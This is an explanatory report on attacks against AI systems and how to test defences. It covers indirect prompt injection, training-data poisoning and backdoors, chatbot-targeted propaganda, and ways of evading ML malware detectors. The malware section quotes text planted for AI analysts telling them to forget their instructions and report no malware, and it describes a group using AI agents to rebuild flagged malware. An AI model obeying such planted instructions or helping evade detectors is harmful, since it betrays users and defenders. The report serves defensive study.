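Armed forces publish little about how well their vision systems resist deception. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its engineers spent several days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one posed as a fir tree. This anecdote about a prototype is weak evidence about equipment in service, but it shows why a test should include crude disguises as well as optimized stickers.

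### Hiding instructions in what a model reads

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the parts and train the model to give some priority over others, but this training can fail. An outsider who can write part of the sequence can therefore try to give the model instructions. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

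Suppose a company's assistant can read email, search internal files and send messages. An attacker emails an employee a notice that looks ordinary but contains an instruction to find certain files and send them to an outside address. Later, the employee asks for a summary of the day's email. The assistant reads the notice and, if it treats the instruction as legitimate, sends the files. The attacker doesn't need gradients, a surrogate model or access to the assistant.

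In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw of this kind in Copilot, its office assistant. Researchers at Aim Security had shown that one email could make Copilot leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Filters and special training make these attacks harder but don't reliably stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related attacks. When the researchers adapted their attack to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

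### Planting documents in the training data

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. One aim is to create a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a chosen trigger appears in its input.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This held at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on data that included documents in which the trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training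 text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

So a larger training set doesn't necessarily protect a model. But the experiment didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and its largest model was small by commercial standards.

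The attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

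0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. The posting could be automated, but the comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

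*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. The researchers planted training documents that linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then trained the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. In one version, the trigger was a company name in a file path, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. For 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, the figure was 10.5%.

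The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens. That is roughly 240 times as much as in the 250-document experiment, although the attack sometimes worked with far less. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests did not drop. An owner who runs only those tests would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Changing a model's opinions seems to be harder. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand over another, again as 0.1% of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred that brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After training to follow instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Planted claims about a brand or a war have to compete with all the other training text on the subject, unlike a trigger that appears nowhere else.

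### What the Pravda network has achieved

The most discussed attempt by a state's supporters to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned that the sites seemed to target chatbots rather than people.

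In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. They concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

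That test used only 13 questions, but a much larger one also found low rates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on subjects the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with its narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Studies that look for weak points find much higher rates. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos found that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only questions about data voids, such as Russia's supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false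 claims in about 70% of answers, though many of these answers attributed the claim to a source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

These results are compatible because they come from very different questions. Most people will rarely ask about a village that only Russian state media mention, but a journalist or military analyst might, and the low average understates the risk for those who do.

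In the village example, too, the models probably found the claim through online search rather than learning it in training, because Russia claimed the village in July 2026 and both models cited reports of the claim. These audits don't show that the Pravda network has changed any model's weights. Ordinary state media may have had more influence on training. The research blog solomonmg reports that state-controlled media in training data affects how models talk about politics, and that newer models complete memorized phrases from it more often than older ones.

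Blocking known propaganda sites only partly solves the problem. When GDI barred Claude from 191 sites, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but there was no clear change in how often the answers agreed with the claims. Other sites may have carried the same stories.

### Checking an application

The owner's check has three steps:

1. List every input that an outsider can write, including indirect ones such as file names, product reviews, calendar invitations and the results of web searches.
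2. Test each input separately, using the finished application with all its filters and tools.
3. Limit what the application may do on the strength of that input alone.

| Input | Test | Limit | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Altered and crudely disguised objects, at several distances and in different light | Require a second sensor, a map or a person to confirm important decisions | Other sensors or staff report objects that the camera system missed |
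| Emails and documents | Harmless planted instructions, such as one to add a code word to the answer | Require approval before the application sends data or spends money | The code word appears, or the application contacts an address the user never mentioned |
| Search results | Questions on subjects that only partisan sites cover | Name the source, and don't present a claim with a single source as fact | Answers state as fact what only one unfamiliar site reports |
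| Training text | Samples from each source, plus tests with the file paths and names found on the owner's own systems | Let agents connect only to approved addresses | An agent tries to download a program from an unknown address |

Even if 300 planted instructions all fail in a test, the true success rate for instructions of that kind could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails containing such instructions might succeed ten times, and one who adapts to the defence could succeed more often.

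The limits therefore matter more than the filters. An assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and can send data out gives an attacker everything needed to steal those files. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The owner should enforce the limit in ordinary program code, because a hidden instruction could make the model ignore a rule in its prompt. Such limits also work against undiscovered backdoors. If an agent's computer can connect only to approved addresses, the command that Hu and colleagues planted could not download anything from the attacker's server.

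## How AI-based malware and intrusion detectors are evaded

Malware and intrusion detectors are classifiers too, but an attacker has to alter a working program or a network connection to fool them. This makes some of the attacks described so far harder and others easier.

### From file to verdict

Most malware detectors first turn a file into a list of numbers, called features. These might record the file's size, whether parts of it look encrypted, who signed it and which Windows functions it uses. A model turns the features into a score, and the product flags the file if the score is above a threshold.

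Suppose a simple detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags anything that scores above 2. Encrypted content adds 2 and the ability to record keystrokes adds 1.5, so a password stealer with both scores 3.5 and the product blocks it. Real detectors have thousands of features and usually more complicated models, but they follow the same steps.

Static analysis examines a file without running it. It is fast, but a program can hide much of what it does until it starts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software therefore monitors running programs on each computer. It records which files a program changes, which other programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts, and looks for suspicious combinations. Many products also send unfamiliar files to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs them under observation.

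*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes how these layers caught a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations. Static analysis let the app pass at first because its code signature looked legitimate. But few other programs in those organizations had the same signer, and the app's contents looked almost random, which suggests compression or encryption. The product then blocked the app based on the sandbox's verdict.

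A network intrusion detector works similarly on traffic. Its features might include how long a connection lasted and how many packets and bytes it carried.

Large services have too many items to run every test on each one, so they arrange the tests in layers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers stop mass attacks, including attempts to learn about the detector through repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. A spammer has to get past all four layers and may not know what triggered a response, because it comes after a delay.

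### Why programs are harder to alter than pictures

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which contains the actual programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector calculates from them. If z is a malicious program, φ converts a program to features and h gives the score, the attacker needs a change T such that

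h(φ(T(z))) ≤ threshold, and T(z) still does what z did

An attacker can use gradient search to find pixel values that fool an image classifier, then set those values directly in the picture. This doesn't work with a program, because φ, the function that turns a program into a list of features, can't be reversed. Many programs share the same features, and some lists of features don't correspond to any working program. For example, changing "records keystrokes" from 1 to 0 in the list is easy, but a password stealer that needs that function won't work without it.

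Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an attack has to meet:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. Often they can add code but not safely remove it.
- The altered program must still do its job.
- It must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any clean-up before the model sees the file, such as the removal of code that never runs.

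Changes also have side effects, because code that an attacker borrows from a harmless program to gain one harmless-looking feature brings other features with it. In the example above, suppose each feature typical of video games lowers the score by 0.5. Three of them would lower the password stealer's score from 3.5 to 2, which is just low enough to pass. But if each piece of borrowed code also adds a suspicious feature worth 0.1, three pieces leave the score at 2.3, and the attacker needs a fourth to reach 1.9.

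To show that an attack could meet all four constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The inserted code never ran, but it would be hard for clean-up tools to recognize as unused. They tested the altered apps on DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and on a hardened version of it. Every app evaded both detectors, though evading the hardened version required adding more features. Each app took only a few minutes to make on average.

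That 100% excludes apps on which the researchers' software crashed, and it applies to an attacker who knows the detector's weights. The altered apps behaved exactly as before, so a product that monitored them as they ran would have had as much evidence against them as against the originals.

Attackers can alter malware as much as they like, provided it still works, whereas someone may notice a heavily altered picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) points out that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is no more obviously altered than one with ten.

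Network traffic gives the attacker less freedom, because its features depend on one another. For example, padding packets to change their average size also changes the total number of bytes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical, both because of this dependence and because outsiders normally can't see the detector's weights or query it. It considers it more realistic for attackers to change traffic blindly, without knowing anything about the detector. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), earlier reviews of these attacks ignored that modern detectors change over time, which could make an evasion obsolete before anyone uses it.

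### Adding what the model trusts

An attacker can often evade a detector by adding harmless-looking content and leaving the suspicious content unchanged. The simple spam filters that researchers got past in 2004 were vulnerable to this. Suppose a filter flags messages that score above 1, adds 3 for "prize" and subtracts 0.5 for each ordinary office word. A spammer can get a message containing "prize" through by adding four office words, which lower its score from 3 to 1.

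In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that a similar trick worked on PROTECT, Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network. Skylight studied the product and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to avoid false alarms. When Skylight added text from the game to the end of malicious files, the product accepted most of them, even though the malware still ran as before.

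Skylight and Cylance disagree about how often the trick works. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight as reporting that it worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance reported 50% from its own tests and objected to the word "universal". Even at 50%, an attacker with five malicious files would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if each file's chance of passing were independent.

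Cylance released a fix within three days that removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the remaining features almost certainly still gave an attacker enough to evade the detector. It also expected Skylight's method of finding such features to work on other companies' products.

Later research supports that view. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes altering malware by adding references to 20 Windows functions typical of a chosen kind of harmless software. This cut the share of malware that a laboratory detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners, the number of scanners that flagged the altered files fell by 54.5% on average. At that rate, a file first flagged by 40 scanners would still be flagged by about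 18. The test covered only static scanning.

### Practising on a public model

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes that attackers rarely have access to a commercial product's internals. Gmail was an exception. It used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send the attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail was running the same weights. An attacker therefore had an exact copy on which to develop attacks, without having to steal or query Gmail's model.

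An attacker could get a malicious PDF past the malware scanner by making Magika mistake it for another type of file, because the PDF scanner would then never examine it. Nasr and colleagues used gradient search to choose which bytes to change, changing only bytes that didn't affect how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file formats.

With Gmail's permission, they then sent an altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions, because they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't already detect. They also had to remove the file extension, which might have stopped some recipients' computers from opening the file.

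Using a privately trained version of the model would have protected Google only partly. Nasr and colleagues trained a second version that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. With ten bytes changed, files altered to fool one version also fooled the other 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker targeted the known model directly. An attacker could close much of that gap by practising on several surrogate models at once. Google has since deployed a stronger defence, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

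A stolen detector would be as useful to an attacker as a public one. A surrogate model trained on a detector's verdicts would be nearly as useful, as the attacks on 11 antivirus products described in the first section showed.

### Learning from repeated answers

An attacker can also learn directly from the product, without a surrogate. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides how to alter a piece of malware and when to query the detector to check the result. The program saw only the detector's yes-or-no answers. Across seven Android malware detectors, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. The reported relative improvement over earlier methods is 20.9% to 39.2%, which implies that those methods succeeded about 57% to 65% of the time.

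What the program learned also carried over to new malware and other detectors. An attacker could therefore do much of the resource-intensive practice on one product and reuse the results against another.

Skilled people can evade detectors without such a program. In 2021, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which has covered both malware and phishing, challenged participants to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied the results, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries therefore leaves out the attacker's time, which may matter more.

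### Text written for an AI analyst

Some security teams now extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model whether the file is malicious. An attacker who wrote the file can put hidden instructions to the model in that text, as described in the previous section.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program, uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, that contained text instructing any AI model reading it to forget its instructions and report finding no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the trick failed on both. The program looked unfinished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

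*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces this technique to a January 2025 script that gave attackers remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI models, described the script as only generating prime numbers. Attackers from at least four separate groups copied the comment word for word into nine other scripts. By July 2026, Fetterman's employer, Cisco Talos, had collected 84 samples from four families of malware designed to influence AI analysis.

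Other malware is designed to make the AI model stop its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea, that contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. If the model treats these messages as real, it may stop because its tools appear to have failed. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently to make the model refuse to read further. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found a similar trick in malware linked to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia.

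There is little evidence about how well any of this works. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the fake messages, and BugsToday notes that no public report on ESET's discovery names a product or model that the trick defeated. A month after someone uploaded the Mac program to VirusTotal, none of the static scanners there flagged it. The fake messages probably contributed little to this, because they were aimed at language models.

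The best available figure comes from Fetterman, who reports that the most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That would be a serious weakness in a system that relied on a language model alone. If other checks independently caught 90% of the same files, about 3.5% would get past both the model and those checks.

Fetterman adds that a defender can always find the text, because it must be readable to influence a model. This is true in principle, but a search for known phrases would miss new wording. Attackers have little reason to stop trying, because the text is easy to add and does nothing when the program runs.

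### Agents that rebuild flagged malware

Criminals and spies have long rewritten their malware when antivirus companies learned to recognize it. The work took time and skill, so each new detection slowed the attacker down. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group, which it tracks as GTG-20006, had passed much of this work to AI agents running on Claude. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

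The group's agents worked in a loop:

1. They monitored whether security products detected the group's malware.
2. When a product flagged something, they identified the parts responsible and changed them.
3. They rebuilt the malware and repeated the process until nothing flagged it.
4. The new version then went to the servers from which victims would download it.

People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Some of the group's malware also used a cruder way to avoid detection: it blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so the computer never received new detections.

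A simple model shows how the loop could change the defender's costs. Suppose security companies take D hours to recognize a new version of the malware, and the attacker takes R hours to replace it. The share of the time that the malware goes undetected is

D / (D + R)

If both take 72 hours, the share is 50%. If agents cut the attacker's time to two hours, the share rises to 97%, and doubling the defender's speed would then lower it only to 95%. The defender's money would be better spent on detecting things that are harder to change than a file's appearance, such as what the malware does when it runs.

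These times are invented, because Anthropic published none. It also didn't report how many rebuilds the agents made, how many succeeded or which security products they evaded. It wrote that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but claimed only that attackers could outpace new detections "at least in theory". Malware that passes the attacker's own checks may still get caught on a victim's computer, where EDR software can monitor its behaviour. Anthropic can study what the group asked Claude to do, but security companies hold most of the records that would show whether it worked.

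GTG-20006 isn't the only group to have automated this kind of testing. The security company Sophos found another attacker's AI-driven laboratory for testing malware against EDR products. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the laboratory had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. These figures don't measure how many of the techniques worked.

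Such cases still seem to be rare. In the year to June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 of its customers' security cases as involving AI, but on review confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34. Its analysts found four more, including one in which the attacker used the coding tool Cursor to help avoid detection.

Unit 42 collected 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI, which could be as slight as "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on computers that Palo Alto Networks protected, and its products detected all of them. But its records end in June 2025, six months before the earliest operations in Anthropic's report. The collection also can't include malware that nobody has found. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks also have an interest in showing that their products work.

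### Do real attackers need mathematics?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied the phishing pages described in the first section, where attackers had evaded a detector just by cropping and blurring images. Most of the pages that the detector had trouble classifying were simply unlike anything in its training data.

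*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's in-house team of attackers, recommends testing simple techniques first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks described as real-world, most of them from MITRE's catalogue, and notes that some were demonstrations by researchers, with no evidence that anyone would want to carry them out in earnest.

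The lack of known cases of attackers computing gradients is weak evidence that they don't, because an altered file doesn't show how the attacker chose the alterations. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that nobody can yet prove it.

As far as anyone can tell, the newer cases fit the claim that real attackers don't use gradients. GTG-20006 had a language model edit whatever a product flagged, and the attackers who used hidden messages just wrote sentences. The attack on Gmail did use gradients, but it was carried out by researchers. They argue that it was easier than writing malware to fool the specialized scanner, so a criminal might have had good reason to do the same. The attack depended on Google having published the exact model Gmail used, which few security companies do.

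The conclusion that defenders can give this research a low priority is less certain, because it depends on how much effort attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that optimizing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious signs of a common origin. Coding agents reduce the effort of building such a tool. The GTG-20006 loop also does by trial and error much of what a gradient-based attack does by calculation. It finds which parts of a file trigger the detector and changes them until the detector no longer flags the file.

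Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, doubts that AI has changed very much. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Hutchins argues that attackers automated their work long before AI, and that the defences against even the fastest attacks are familiar and don't require AI. WannaCry infected millions of systems without a language model, so the point about speed is strong. But a worm like that only copies itself, and doesn't work out why an antivirus product blocked it and rewrite that part before trying again.

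How much the rewriting matters depends on how long a new detection works before the attacker evades it. Security companies could measure that time from their own records by comparing attacker groups that use agents with those that don't.

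## Testing and strengthening an AI-based detector

A detector's score on ordinary malware poorly predicts how well it will perform once attackers alter their files. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested Android malware detectors under both conditions. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They then repeated the experiment with an attacker who knew the detector's weights and added code from harmless apps to every malicious one. The monthly updates also included the altered apps, so the detectors could learn from them.

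The results use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with the true positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | F1, unaltered malware | F1, altered malware | Detected malware that then evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1% | 9.1% | 80.7% |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
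| MalSets without its safeguard | 48.1% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% |

LightGBM and MalSets, the researchers' own design, are almost tied on unaltered malware. A buyer who saw only that column would have no reason to prefer either. (All the scores are low, partly because the apps were up to three years newer than the original training data.)

### A test in six steps

An owner can test a detector against attack as follows:

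1. Fix the false positive rate, and set the threshold using harmless files that play no other part in the test.
2. Train on older files and test on newer ones.
3. Write down what the attacker can see and how many queries they can send.
4. Tell the testers how the defences work and give them time to adapt.
5. Run the altered files to confirm that they still work.
6. Report the detection rate before and after the attack, at the same threshold.

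Unless the test fixes the false-alarm rate first, a vendor can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used fixed false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Testing at lower rates requires more harmless files. At 0.1%, a thousand harmless files would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

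*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) showed that malware detectors score much lower when tested on apps newer than their training data, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. When apps from all five years were randomly split between training and testing, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.85. When it was trained on 2014 apps and tested on those from the next four years, it scored 0.47. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. A random split puts nearly every malware family in the test set into the training set too, while a detector in service keeps encountering new families.

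They also require harmless and malicious files to come from the same period, because otherwise the detector may just learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% for Android. With apps mixed at random and 90% malware in both training and testing, DREBIN's score rose to 0.98, more than twice its score under realistic conditions.

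### A public set of evasive malware

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files, already split by date. The training set covers 52 weeks and the test set covers the next 12. A standard model without special tuning caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a 1% false positive rate.

A separate "challenge" set holds 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. The model's area under the precision–recall curve, roughly its average precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the challenge test. Malware was much rarer in the challenge test, which by itself lowers precision. But the model scored 0.899 on another test, where malware was even rarer and came from 75 families it had never seen, so the evasiveness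 of the challenge files probably explains most of the drop.

The challenge set is an easy first check for a vendor, but it leaves out any malware that every product still misses after a month, because the dataset labels those files harmless. The set's files also come from attackers who were evading other products, so testing on them can't replace attacking the vendor's own product.

### Letting the testers adapt

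How often an attacker evades a detector depends heavily on what the attacker can access. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, an attacker who saw only DeepDrebin's verdicts and added code at random evaded it 49.5% of the time, while one who knew its weights always succeeded. An evasion rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker's access.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is final, knowing how it works. If the owner then changes the defence, the testers have to start again. Most researchers who propose defences for language models don't test them against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of the 12 defences they tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.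 Two of the defences, which help the model keep to the user's task, stopped about 99% of a fixed set of hidden instructions, but adapted instructions beat both more than 95% of the time.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline. They also help testers check their adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence. If the two do equally well, the testers probably haven't found the right attack yet.

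Testers should try several attacks and count a file as evasive if any of them works. Two attacks that each succeed on 30 of 100 files may together succeed on 30 to 60 of them.

### Counting evasions properly

An altered malware file counts as an evasion only if it still works. Li and colleagues attacked one Windows malware detector in two ways. The first attack changed the numbers that the detector calculates from a file, and succeeded every time. The second changed the programs themselves without breaking them, and succeeded 13% of the time. Only the first attacker knew the detector's weights, which explains part of the gap, but the altered numbers may not match any working program. To check that an altered program still works, testers can run it and the original in a sandbox and compare which files they change and which addresses they contact.

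The evasion rate normally covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so it can flatter a weak detector. The more useful figure is

detection after attack = detection before attack × (1 − evasion rate)

Suppose detector A catches 90% of malware and detector B catches 50%. Attackers then modify the malware, and 10% of what A caught now evades it, compared with 5% for B. B has the lower evasion rate, but after the attack it catches 47.5% of all malware, while A catches 81%.

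Small tests leave a lot of room for bad luck. If the true evasion rate is p, the chance of seeing no evasions in 50 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

If none of 50 attempts evades the detector, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an attacker with 12 files has a roughly even chance of getting at least one through. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts closely approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without an evasion. Five evasions in 50 attempts would put the true rate between about 3% and 22%.

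Published tests can be this small. To compare nine versions of their detector fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine had caught, which in one month left 54 files. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but fifty variants of one program give little more information than one. Even many attempts don't cover attacks that the testers didn't think of.

### Training on the attacks

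In adversarial training, the developer attacks the detector, adds the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", retrains, and repeats. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of average [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(θ, x′) ]

where Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of file x that still work. In other words, the detector should do as well as possible against the worst version of each file.

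McFadden and colleagues trained seven Android detectors on apps altered by the learning program they had built to evade them. After 15 rounds, an attacker who knew the weights succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a second attack, which always picks the change that helps most at each step, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Training on the second attack instead worked much less well, leaving success rates of 62.4% and 35.6%. Its step-by-step choices produced less varied examples. Training on the learning program's examples did, however, lower F1 on unaltered apps from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month.

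The protection depends heavily on knowing the attacker's tools. When the researchers trained the detectors on only half of the available code fragments, an attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, and one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Routine updates also weaken the protection. Over three years, the average attack success rate was 0.1% without updates and 19.4% with monthly retraining. Adding new evasions to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary updates. These last figures come from attackers that had stopped learning, so one that kept learning would probably do better.

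Li and colleagues also found that training gave their Windows detector only narrow protection. Training on altered programs cut the success rate of that attack from 13% to 5% with little downside, but the attack on the detector's input numbers still succeeded every time. A more thorough version of the training cut the first attack's success rate to 3%, but it took 77 times as long as ordinary training and lowered detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44%.

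Nasr and colleagues judged that adversarial training would make Gmail's file-type model too inaccurate. Training against changes of ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Google instead scrambles each input with a secret key, using one round of the AES cipher, before passing it to the model. An attacker without the key can still train practice models, but only on differently scrambled data, and attacks that work on those models rarely work on Google's. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. It doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the key or can send the real system enough queries.

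### Making the score hard to push down

Another approach is to rely on features that malware can't easily change. Ransomware, for example, has to rewrite many files, but its author can easily change the text it contains. The detector gives up useful information this way, and the gain may be small. RAMDA, which was designed to resist evasion, uses 379 hand-picked permissions, system functions and similar features. When McFadden and colleagues practised on a similar detector first, they evaded detectors that used RAMDA's features 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% for detectors that used DREBIN's much larger set.

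Features that are hard to remove don't help if the attacker can outweigh them by adding harmless ones. A monotone model prevents this because adding content can never lower its score. In the simplest version, no feature has a negative weight. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that monotone models can be robust to such additions, so the protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

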